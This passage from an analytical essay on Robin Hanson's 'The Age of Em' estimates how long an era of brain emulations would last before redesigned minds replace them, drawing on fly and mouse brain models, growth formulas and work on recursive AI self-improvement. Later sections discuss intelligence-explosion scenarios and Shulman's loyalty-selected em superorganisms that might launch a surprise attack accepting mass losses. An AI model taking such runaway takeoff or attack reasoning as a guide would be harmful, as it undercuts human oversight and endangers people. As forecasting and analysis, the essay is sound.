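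Hanson calls the inference weak and says it rests on "a rough pattern in only three data points", and even those three are uncertain. Nobody knows when reasoning and language evolved, so nobody can confirm that they evolved in the middle of the forager era. By Hanson's dates, the industrial era has lasted 16 to 24 decades, the idea of the computer is 20 decades old, and computers became widespread about three decades ago. The computer therefore took almost the whole era to develop, so it isn't much evidence that anything special happens in the middle of an era.

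The proposal is still worth considering apart from the historical pattern. Sharing brain states wouldn't at first require anyone to alter a cell, but an em who did half her thinking on outside hardware would have a mind organised in a new way, and she might easily outcompete one who didn't. The main obstacle is that someone would have to learn what the brain states mean. Devices that move a limb in response to brain signals show that this is possible for simple intentions, but a step in a legal argument probably involves many more neurons and varies more between people. A bad translation could also be worse than none, because the receiving em might experience a false thought as her own.

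### A new design that keeps only the principles

In the largest change, designers would discard the wiring of any particular brain and keep only general principles, such as how the cortex learns. The result would be neuromorphic AI, unless the designers also gave it some of an em's memories or values.

Byrnes argues that researchers would discover these principles before they finished the first em. If they hadn't, working ems would make the principles much easier to find. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings of a brain's normal activity often aren't enough to determine a model's parameters, and researchers also need to see how the brain responds when they disturb particular cells. In living animals, they can do this to only some of the cells, for a limited time. In an em, a researcher could record every cell and disturb any of them, then restore the saved state and try again.

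Engineers can check a tweaked, pruned or distilled em against the em they started from, and any difference is a possible fault. Designers of a new mind would have no original to compare it with, so it could lack something important that nobody had thought to test, such as the ability to notice that a colleague is upset. Hanson expects the most deeply rooted features of human minds to last longest, including those that support social interaction or embody shared standards. Ems might be reluctant to work with minds that lacked these features.

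There is good evidence that a new design can perform at least some of a brain's functions. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) points out that many artificial networks with very different connections can learn the same task. So a designer who wants a mind that can see doesn't have to copy the visual cortex. It is less clear that a different design could reproduce a person's judgement or character, because nobody can yet specify these as tasks.

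### Predicting the effect of a change from the wiring

All this work would go faster if engineers could look at a scan and tell what a change would do. Researchers have begun to test how far that is possible in flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, describe the most direct test, using Berkeley's model of a fruit fly's brain. It contains about 127,400 neurons, all of which follow the same rule. If v is a neuron's voltage, v₀ its resting voltage and g its input from other neurons, then

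dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) ÷ T

where T is 20 milliseconds. The voltage drifts back towards −52 millivolts when there is no input, and the neuron fires if it reaches −45. Each time a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the input to the next one in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The team took almost every number in the model from earlier research and chose only the strength of a single synapse. The strengths of the connections never change, which is why the model can't learn.

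The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether MN9 fired, a motor neuron that helps a real fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 run out of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths of the connections, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. The team then silenced 200 neurons one at a time. In the model, 14 neurons could each make MN9 fire when activated alone and noticeably weakened its response to sugar when silenced.

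To check predictions of this kind, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies.

| Model's prediction | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Will extend it | 10 types | 1 type |
| Will not extend it | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 92. The better evidence is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that had an effect and wrongly predicted an effect for only one other. Over all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, it was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

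Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding except when the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed this. The model was also tested on the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, and the model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. When the team silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group could activate the cell too. Nobody had yet tested that result in a living fly, but a redesigner would need predictions like it to know which cells to remove to give a pathway a new effect.

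The model's failures were mostly of two kinds. Its neurons are silent unless something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit, and the model missed inhibitory cells that affect feeding in real flies. It also missed a cell type that seems to work through neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act slowly and over long distances. Both gaps would matter more in a model of a person. Neuropeptides and similar signals affect hunger, mood and attention, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still largely omit these effects.

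A second model shows that the right wiring and the right behaviour may still not determine a network's internal activity. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons in the part of a fly's visual system that detects motion. They knew the connections but not the properties of the cells, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, and repeated the training to produce 50 versions. They compared the versions' activity with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten best versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark.

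But the versions differed in how they modelled a cell type called T4c, which detects upward motion in real flies. In some versions T4c detected upward motion, in some downward, and in some neither. The upward and downward versions did almost equally well at the task, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316. An engineer who had only the wiring and the test score could easily pick the wrong version, and her predictions about changes to those cells would be wrong. Measuring a few cells would let her rule out the wrong versions, because those in which T4c behaved correctly also had the right behaviour in two of the cell types that feed into it.

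The same team's results also bear on pruning. When they treated the four subtypes of T4 as one type, and did the same for the related T5, the model did just as well. When they treated all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another, its predictions were about as poor as those of a model with random values. Separately, they tried to reconstruct each cell's activity in small artificial networks from the wiring and the task. The median correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when each network had 10% of its possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80%. If brains are as densely connected as Hanson believes, engineers may learn little from wiring alone. Adding rough measurements of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

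The motion model can't learn either, because its 734 parameters stay fixed after training. Lappalainen and colleagues leave changes in the synapses to richer models.

Training a model on behaviour is another way to predict the effects of damage. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recorded how the males courted females. They trained an artificial network with one unit for each type, switching off the matching unit whenever they trained it on a fly with a silenced type. The network predicted how a male would move and sing from about 300 milliseconds of what he saw, and it captured how this behaviour differed depending on which type was silenced. It also explained about 35% of the variation in the activity of five types, without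 having been trained on recordings of that activity.

That network isn't a map of the fly's wiring, and its connections stay fixed after training. Its main biological result is that courtship depends on many cell types together, and silencing any single type had less effect than blindness. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, an analysis of the whole fly brain, instead describes small circuits that work largely independently, so stimulating one has little effect outside it. That would make brains easier to alter one part at a time, but the result comes from a simplified model, and researchers still have to test it by disturbing real neurons.

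Mammalian models have become much larger but have passed fewer tests of this kind. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one animal. Anton Arkhipov, who led the institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and takes up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that rate, a test lasting six subjective months would take 16 years to run.

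The cortex model can't learn, because it has no rules for changing its synapses. It also leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and represents the senses only crudely. Arkhipov thought Fugaku could hold a similar model of a whole monkey brain, but warned that running a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. His Japanese counterpart, Tadashi Yamazaki, calls the cortex model "only the first step" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The developers hope to use the model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages networks of neurons.

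Even a perfect model of damage would leave engineers a long way from improving a mind. Someone who owned a working em could make a lesion in a copy and watch what happened, but she would still need to know which changes were worth trying. Researchers could use the fly model to narrow 200 neurons down to 14 because they knew exactly what they were looking for, which was whether one motor neuron fired. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the model's neurons, whereas the cells involved in a lawyer's judgement are probably spread over much of her brain, and no single neuron's activity shows whether that judgement is better.

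A change in behaviour may not be an improvement. When Cowley and colleagues silenced a cell type called LC6, the males chased females more persistently. That might help a male to mate, or it might waste his energy and expose him to predators, and a model trained to predict his movements can't show which. Employers would face the same problem with an em who worked longer hours after a change to her brain. They might find out only after subjective months whether she had also become worse at learning, and no current brain model could be used to predict this, because none of those described here can learn.

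## How long the era lasts under different assumptions

The era would end soon if replacing ems took little research, or if that research went much faster than the rest of the economy grew. Hanson weighed the amount of research needed against its relative speed when he calculated ten doublings for AI software, and the same arithmetic works for redesign.

### A formula for any replacement

The earlier formula for AI software can cover redesign too, although this is a generalisation of Hanson's reasoning and not something he proposed. In symbols,

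doublings = N ÷ (s × f)

where N is the number of innovation steps, or doublings of ability, that remain when ems come to do most of the work, s is the share of economic growth that comes from innovation, and f is the speed of redesign research relative to innovation on average. The table assumes that the economy doubles once a month and, except in the last row, that ems run at 1,000 times human speed.

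| Assumptions | Doublings | Calendar time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10, s = 1, f = 1 | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| N = 10, s = 0.5, f = 1 | 20 | 20 months | 1,700 years |
| N = 10, s = 1, f = 2 | 5 | 5 months | 420 years |
| N = 10, s = 1, f = 100 | 0.1 | 3 days | 8 years |
| N = 1, s = 1, f = 1 | 1 | 1 month | 83 years |
| N = 10, s = 1, f = 1, ems at human speed | 10 | 10 months | 10 months |

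The era still lasts several months if s and f change moderately. It almost disappears only if f is very large or N is very small. If N were 1 and f were 100, it would last about seven hours.

Hanson argues that running ems faster should not much increase economic growth, so an era of ems at human speed would last the same ten calendar months. That is too short for such an em to have a career, let alone for a new culture to develop.

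Nobody has estimated N for redesign, and even for AI software it could be far below Hanson's figure of ten if human-level AI is decades rather than centuries away. One discovery could also cover many steps at once. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson describing such a case, in which a small team with very few resources finds a big innovation in its AI system's architecture and quickly pulls ahead. Hanson thinks this unlikely, but the formula can't rule it out because it takes N as given.

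The formula also leaves out the time a replacement needs to spread. Redesigned minds that ran on the same computers as ems could spread as fast as their owners could copy files. If they needed a new kind of chip, factories would first have to build it, and an economy that doubles once a month takes about a month to build as much hardware as it already has. The three-day era in the table is therefore possible only if redesigned minds can run on the ems' computers.

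### Three centuries of research in a tenth of a second

Hanson described an extreme version of the case for a short era so that he could answer it. A project puts a million ems to work on AI software. They are all copies of top researchers, each 100 times as productive as an average one, and they run at a million times human speed. Until then, the field has had only a thousand average researchers. The project is therefore faster by a factor of

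(1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000,000) ÷ 1,000 = 10¹¹

and work that would have taken three centuries takes about a tenth of a second. The reward for reaching human-level AI first is supposed to justify the cost. The same argument would apply to a project that redesigned minds.

The most basic of Hanson's four objections is that nobody could pay for the project. Each of these researchers would cost at least as much as a million ems at human speed, so the team would cost at least as much as a trillion of them. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on one field, and a whole em era could pass in the meantime.

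Such fast ems would also find it hard to work as a team. Hanson calculates that ems at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, because signals take too long to travel further. At a million times human speed, the limit is 15 metres.

He also objects that fast ems would speed up most other research as well. Suppose ems make a share p of all innovation k times faster and leave the rest as it was. AI research then moves faster than the average field by

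f = k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

When k is very large, f is close to 1 ÷ p. If ems can speed up half of all innovation, f is about 2 however fast they run, and it reaches 100 only if they can speed up 1% or less. Hanson expects p to be high, because fields that depend only moderately on slow physical processes could spend more money to compensate. However, the formula assumes that rapid progress in one field makes up for slow progress in another. If people need both software and houses, and houses improve slowly, the economy might not grow much faster than house-building, and f could be far higher than 1 ÷ p.

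The factor of 100 for quality is doubtful too. Some researchers publish many times more than others, but Hanson argues that nobody could have predicted most of the difference in advance, so young copies of a star researcher might do much worse on another problem. He accepts that people differ more in pure mathematics but thinks the field contributes only a small part of innovation.

His last objection is that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Doubling a field's researchers may double its papers without doubling useful progress, since most innovation happens outside formal research and advances in one field often depend on others. He writes that in some measured cases progress has been closer to proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. If it were proportional to the number itself, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, and he sees little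 sign that they do.

Square-root returns help him less than one might expect. The square root of 10¹¹ is about 316,000, which would reduce three centuries of work to about eight hours. Without the factor of 100 for quality, the work would take three and a half days. The square root may also be the wrong rule for speed, because many researchers working side by side can duplicate one another's results, while one researcher who thinks a thousand times faster avoids that problem. If the square root applies only to the number and quality of researchers, and their speed counts in full, three centuries of work take about 30 seconds.

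If someone could employ such a team, diminishing returns of this size could not keep the em era going. Hanson's case depends far more on whether anyone could afford the team and on how much of the research has to wait for slow physical steps.

### What an em economy could afford

If ems at the start of the era do as much work as four billion people, a little more than today's world workforce, and 1% of that work goes into research on replacing them, the research has the equivalent of 40 million people working at human speed. The economy would have to grow 25,000 times larger, which takes between 14 and 15 doublings, to employ the trillion researchers Hanson describes at the same share. It would need about 11 doublings if a tenth of all work went into this research, and 8 if all of it did. At one doubling a month, the era would have lasted between eight months and more than a year before anyone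 could hire that many researchers.

But a project might succeed with far fewer than a trillion researchers. If n₀ is the number of researchers in the field before ems and n the number afterwards, research speeds up by a factor of

(n ÷ n₀)^λ

where λ is 1 if returns are proportional and 0.5 if they follow the square root. The table starts with n at 40 million, doubles it every month as the economy grows, and shows how long the three centuries of work would take.

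| Researchers before ems | Proportional returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 3 months | 12 months |

Diminishing returns matter much more with a workforce that the economy could afford. They lengthen an era of days to half a year, or an era of three months to a year. The number of people working on AI before ems arrive matters just as much. That number is now far more than a thousand, so a given number of ems is a smaller proportional increase and the era lasts longer. But the field may now be much less than three centuries from its goal, which would shorten the era.

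Ems could also start doing research before the era begins. A firm might pay for copies of an outstanding researcher while ems still cost too much for ordinary jobs, and anything the copies achieved would reduce N. This early workforce might be small, since Binder estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 ems. But 2,000 copies of the best person in a field might still change it a lot, especially if they worked for years while ems got cheaper.

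### Whether ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much progress research produces as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, and estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, the United States has 23 times as many researchers as in the 1930s, but overall productivity grows somewhat more slowly. Each researcher contributes about 1/41 as much to the growth rate as in the 1930s, and the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

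Their model describes this with a number β. If A is the level of ability in a field, S the number of researchers and α a constant, then

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

so each researcher contributes less as A rises, and a larger β means a steeper decline. When the field grows steadily, A grows at the rate of S divided by β. If the number of researchers rises in step with an em economy, the economy must double β times for each step, and N steps take N × β doublings. Applying the estimates of Bloom and colleagues to an era with ten steps gives a very wide range.

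| If redesign research were like | β | Doublings needed for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Improving corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 45 to 72 |
| Innovation in the US economy as a whole | 3.4 | 34 |
| Improving computer chips | 0.2 | 2 |

The middle row also gives a rough value for s. For the economy as a whole, f is 1 by definition, so a β of 3.4 implies that innovation would supply only about 0.3 of growth if research effort grew no faster than output. At one doubling a month, ten steps would take almost three years, longer than Hanson's estimate.

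These figures leave out the sudden arrival of copied researchers. In this model, progress depends on the total number of researcher-years, so a workforce that starts a thousand times larger saves roughly ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The era would still be long if redesign resembled innovation in general, but it would barely exist if redesign resembled chip development.

The history of computer chips also suggests that one field can improve much faster than others for decades. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for more than forty years, while overall productivity grew by about 1.5% a year. To keep this up, the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold. But chips had improved quickly from the start, so we can't infer from them whether a surge of researchers could suddenly speed up a slow field.

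Research in a young field may also get easier before it gets harder. Years of life saved per clinical trial of cancer treatments rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Redesign research would be very young when the first ems arrived, so it might go through a similar period of easy gains, which would shorten the era.

Economists have raised two objections to this way of measuring research. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, criticise Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year. Research often takes years to contribute to growth, so a recent expansion could look less productive than it is. The second objection, described in an OECD analysis, is about units. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant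 and corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year. That gain is a falling percentage of a rising yield, but some economists argue that ideas are not getting harder to find as long as the same effort brings the same absolute gain.

The choice of units affects how large N should be. To end the era, redesigned minds only have to become enough better or cheaper than ems to displace them, not keep doubling in ability. Researchers might move toward this fixed target at a steady pace even while percentage gains shrink.

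Bloom and colleagues assume for simplicity that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas at any given moment, though they also test the case where λ is 0.75. They note that a rapid expansion may work less well than a gradual one, because people duplicate one another's work and employers run out of talented recruits. Employers of ems would not run out of talent, since the millionth copy of a brilliant researcher is as able as the first. Duplication might be worse with ems, because copies with the same memories would tend to have the same ideas. Employers could reduce it by training copies in different specialties, which takes subjective years but very little calendar time if the copies run fast.

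### Research that makes researchers cheaper

So far the number of em researchers has grown only as fast as the economy. It could grow faster if their own work made ems cheaper, which was the basis of Shulman's argument for a sudden takeoff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine the equivalent question for AI models that help with AI research. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more people or computers. In their model it does so if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

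- the return to research, which is how fast training becomes more efficient relative to the growth of research effort
- how strongly research effort responds to better AI
- how strongly the quality of AI responds to more efficient training

One analysis estimates the return to research at about 1, because training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of researchers and the computing used for experiments. It measures the quality of AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By its estimates, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

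The observed effect is smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points in little more than a year, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the effect to be growing. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a note on the work (METR, 2026) in which two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

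The return to research carries over to ems more easily than the other two numbers. A return of 1 means that ability doubles each time research effort doubles, the same as a β of 1. Ten steps would then take ten doublings, which is Hanson's original figure. But in one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, AI developers become ten times as efficient each year, not three times. The return would then be about 2, and ten steps would take about five doublings.

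The thresholds of 15% and 9% don't carry over, because they describe AI models that become more capable, and a cheaper em is no more capable than before. But the simpler feedback in Shulman's argument still applies, because halving the computing that an em needs doubles the number of em researchers. Let r be the return to research on emulation software, and σ the share of research spending that pays for ems rather than for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a laboratory spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the strength of its effect on total research effort. Progress on a fixed amount of hardware therefore accelerates if

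r × σ > 1

Since σ can't be more than 1, this never happens if r is 1 or less. If r were 5, as the estimates for chips imply, ems would need to take up only a little more than a fifth of the spending. So an explosion of the kind Shulman described would require emulation software to improve more like chips than like crops, and nobody has measured which it would resemble.

The share σ might be small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. Em researchers would run on the same computers as their experiments, so a laboratory that ran more of them would have less computing left for testing their ideas. But relying on humans for judgement that AI models lack may slow AI research now, and ems would remove that bottleneck because an em could do everything that the person it copied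 could do.

Even if acceleration began, it might not last. When two necessary parts of a calculation each take half the time, making one of them a thousand times faster only about halves the total time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast on one part and then stalls on the other. They also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. In a narrow acceleration, research might quickly improve the software that runs ems but make little progress on minds that could do an accountant's job better than ems. Ems would then become very cheap but keep their jobs.

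*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a separate model: increasing difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress, but progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself. The second possibility matters for ems because the sudden arrival of 40 million copied researchers would speed up research even if r × σ were well below 1, so the era could be short without an intelligence explosion.

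*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to software. It argues that if software improvements alone can drive accelerating progress, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite limits on hardware. The same would be true of ems, because researchers could get their trillion colleagues by making the software 25,000 times more efficient instead of waiting for the economy to grow. But engineers would already have had to cut costs greatly to make ems cheap enough for ordinary work, and would have made the easiest savings by the time the era began.

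### Steps that extra researchers can't shorten

Some research has to wait for a factory, an experiment or a mind that is still learning. If a share q of the steps goes at the ordinary pace and the rest goes f times faster, the formula becomes

doublings = (N ÷ s) × (q + (1 − q) ÷ f)

With N at 10, s at 1 and f at 100, the era lasts three days if no steps are slow. If a tenth of them are slow, it lasts about 1.1 doublings, or just over a month. Raising f to a million would shorten the era by only a few days, since the single slow step takes up most of that time.

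Even software research has to wait for tests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated very roughly that each 1% gain took 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would do that work in less than six hours, or about a minute per 1% gain. If the tests for each 1% gain also took a minute, half the project would be waiting, and thinking even faster could at most double its pace.

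Redesigned minds might need much longer tests. If engineers changed how the cortex learns, they might have to raise the new mind from infancy to find out whether it became a capable adult. An upbringing of twenty subjective years would take about a week at 1,000 times human speed. If each design depended on how the last one had turned out, ten tests in a row would take about ten weeks, however many copies the engineers ran. At Binder's limit of about five times human speed, the ten tests would take about forty years.

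Long-lived ems, such as managers, would take much longer to replace than temporary copies, which need only short tests. Hanson expects temporary copies to do most em work, so altered adult ems could end the era by taking over that work long before anyone had raised a redesigned mind from childhood.

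## Whether competition would replace human-like minds

Even after engineers learn how to alter ems, the altered versions would spread only if employers wanted them and governments and the ems themselves allowed them. Employers in a competitive market would want any em that did the same work for less. It is less clear how many ordinary human traits such an em would lose. A need for rest, a sex drive and a tendency to daydream might make ems less productive, in which case employers would hurry to remove them, or they might be part of what makes people good at their jobs.

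### Alexander's stripped-down workers

Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, discusses Hanson's suggestion in *The Age of Em* that ems might suppress their sexuality, since sex takes time and attention and ems reproduce by copying. The tweak would work like castration, though perhaps ems could switch it on and off. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already has this effect, and he expects the tweak to arrive almost as soon as the em era begins.

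Stimulants worry him more. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can cause addiction and damage health. Ems have no bodies to harm, and an employer could restore a backup of any em whose mind suffered. Engineers could also confine the effect to the brain regions that need it. Employers would then have no reason to withhold stimulants from any worker, and they would raise the dose for an em whose thoughts drifted from work to a subject such as philosophy.

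Alexander also notes that Hanson never mentions wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, in his book. In a human this takes expensive surgery, but in an em it would take a line of code. Ems who controlled the stimulation would no longer need leisure to be happy. If their employers controlled it, Alexander thinks the ems would be worse off than slaves, because employers could make them want nothing except their current task.

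Alexander compares the outcome to the "Ascended Economy", an idea he attributes to the writer Nick Land. Suppose a firm that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Eventually its only investors are banks that also run on algorithms, and its only customers are companies that haul raw materials for other companies. Every step raises profits, but nobody is left to benefit from the batteries. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one full of thoroughly tweaked ems.

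None of these changes reorganises a mind. If Alexander is right, much of what we value in people could disappear while emulations still did most of the world's work, so a long emulation era would not by itself preserve it.

### What breaks and daydreams contribute

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that these traits are more useful than Alexander realised. Breaks make even highly motivated people more productive. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that someone absorbed in a task would miss. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and manage office politics, and love and sex help to maintain relationships. Hanson noted that Alexander himself wrote long, careful essays while holding a demanding full-time job, and doubted that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make him more productive. Hanson offered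 assurances only about the early em era, not about the long term.

The point about office politics is weaker than the others. Political skill helps a worker beat his colleagues, but an employer who can fill a whole team with copies of one em gains nothing when the copies outmanoeuvre one another.

The strongest evidence is about rest. Hanson cites no study in his reply, but Alexander quotes figures from the book. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so someone who works for an hour needs about six minutes to recover. These figures can also be used to estimate roughly what an employer would gain by eliminating breaks.

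| Arrangement | Average output, relative to an em that never tires |
|---|---|
| Works an hour, then rests for six minutes | 88% |
| A fresh copy replaces the em every hour | 97% |
| Engineers remove fatigue altogether | 100% |

Employers could therefore raise output by about 10% by replacing ems with rested copies every hour, without altering anyone's mind. Removing fatigue from the mind itself would add only about 3% more for these ems, but about 13% for ems who have to keep what they learn and so cannot be replaced every hour. Even a 3% gain might determine which ems could pay for their hardware, as with the evicted programmers.

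Shulman cites research on long medical shifts and short breaks from computer work to support his proposal for copies saved at their peak, not to defend breaks. The research shows that being rested is valuable, but not that resting would be valuable to a mind that never got tired.

Mind-wandering could differ from rest. Rest makes up for a weakness, so removing the weakness removes the need for rest. But if a wandering mind does find opportunities, an engineer who removed mind-wandering would need another way to find them. Sleep may belong in both groups, since it relieves tiredness but also seems to help people retain what they have learned. Neither Alexander nor Hanson measures how much daydreaming or love contributes to anyone's work, so the case for keeping these traits is plausible but has much less support than the case for being rested.

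The answer may also depend on the job. Daydreaming is of little use to a copy that exists for an hour to draft one contract, but it might be very useful to the em who decides which contracts a firm needs. Employers could give Alexander's stimulants to temporary copies but not to long-lived ems. Hanson expects temporary copies to do most of the work, so most working ems might lack these traits even if he is right about their value.

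Part of the dispute is about values, which no study of productivity could settle. Hanson accuses Alexander of valuing people only for their leisure, and notes that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging an em's life by whether we would enjoy constant work, since the em might enjoy it. Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects anyway, because he thinks we have reasons to defend our own values even if they are arbitrary.

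### Choosing robot-like people

Employers might get single-minded workers by choosing whom to copy, without altering anyone. In a critique of the book on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why firms wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In a follow-up, he concluded that ems would differ only modestly from AI and that it was silly to discuss their love lives.

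Caplan expects ems to begin as slaves, since most people and their laws would not regard them as human. He argues on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend money frightening them. Copying would also reveal what each em could do. In another Econlib post (2016), he describes an employer who makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives, and then threatens all later copies with pain unless they perform as well.

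In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he could find no rationale for ems so docile that they lacked human-like personalities. Another post there, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong if firms copied robot-like people and enslaved them, but Hanson thought docility made little difference to most of the book.

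Selecting people for docility would mean giving up some ability, and Caplan doesn't estimate how much. Suppose ability is normally distributed and unrelated to docility, and only one person in a thousand is docile enough. The employer then chooses from 8 million people instead of 8 billion. The most able person in the smaller group would typically be about 5.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 6.3 in the larger one. An employer would accept that loss only if docility were worth more, which seems more likely for routine work than for research.

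Caplan's argument also concerns behaviour rather than design. An emulation of the most obedient person in the world would still have a human memory and need as much hardware as any other emulation. Selection could make ems seem more like AI without making them cheaper to run or easier to improve. It could still affect how long the era lasts. If ems were already single-minded, employers would gain less from tweaks that suppressed distractions, but the ems would also be less likely to resist a redesign.

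### When competition removes what we value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could eliminate more than leisure. He imagines that uploads (ems, in Hanson's terms) can connect to mental modules taken from other minds. An upload who needs arithmetic only for her accounts could rent an arithmetic module instead of maintaining the ability herself. She could do the same with language, and even with decisions about her personal life. Modules that followed a common standard would work with more partners and earn more. Uploads who kept all their own abilities would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors would gradually displace them.

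Competition might eventually leave no complete minds. Bostrom imagines a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody whose welfare matters, because none of its parts is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone to reproduce.

Bostrom considers a possible obstacle to replacing human-like minds. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit whatever part makes decisions, so groups of abilities about the size of a human mind would remain the most efficient. He sees no compelling reason to count on this, since human minds may be best only for brains made of neurons. Hanson's account of the brain as densely connected code makes the obstacle more likely. When a reader of Caplan's critique suggested keeping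 an em's intellect and deleting its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this. The reader agreed, but could not imagine anyone emulating a brain without learning how to remove its self-awareness.

Bostrom also doubts that play would survive as a way to advertise something useful, as a peacock's tail advertises health. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need in order to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect an upload directly and certify its abilities, much as lenders now judge wealth more by bank statements than by expensive watches. And the displays that survived might be worthless in themselves, like gang violence.

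He doesn't predict that any of this will happen, but argues that past progress gives us little reason to expect competition to keep producing minds we value. Humans are badly adapted to their present circumstances. If people cared only about leaving descendants, for example, far more would donate to sperm banks. Human generations are too long for selection to have corrected this, but uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection could act on them much faster.

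Bostrom also distinguishes extinction from a shrinking share. People who still loved and played might remain as numerous as before while others did a growing majority of the work. That would end the emulation era even though human-like minds survived.

### Loyalty and risky changes

Shulman's superorganisms would result partly from selection. Their founders would test an em's loyalties thoroughly, save it in the state that passed, and delete each copy made from that state before experience changed its values. Even a selfish em would have reason to make its descendants more loyal than it was. If it planned to make two copies and cared equally about both, it would want them to care about each other.

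Such a group could also take risks that others would not. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism might attack anyway because the loss would be much like the daily deletion and replacement of its copies.

Competition could force less dramatic risks on everyone. Suppose a tweak raises output by 10% but drives one copy in twenty insane. If the employer can delete the failures cheaply, average output still rises by 4.5%, and rivals who refuse the tweak fall behind. Shulman warns that such changes could eventually produce a population in which earlier humans and ems would see no value.

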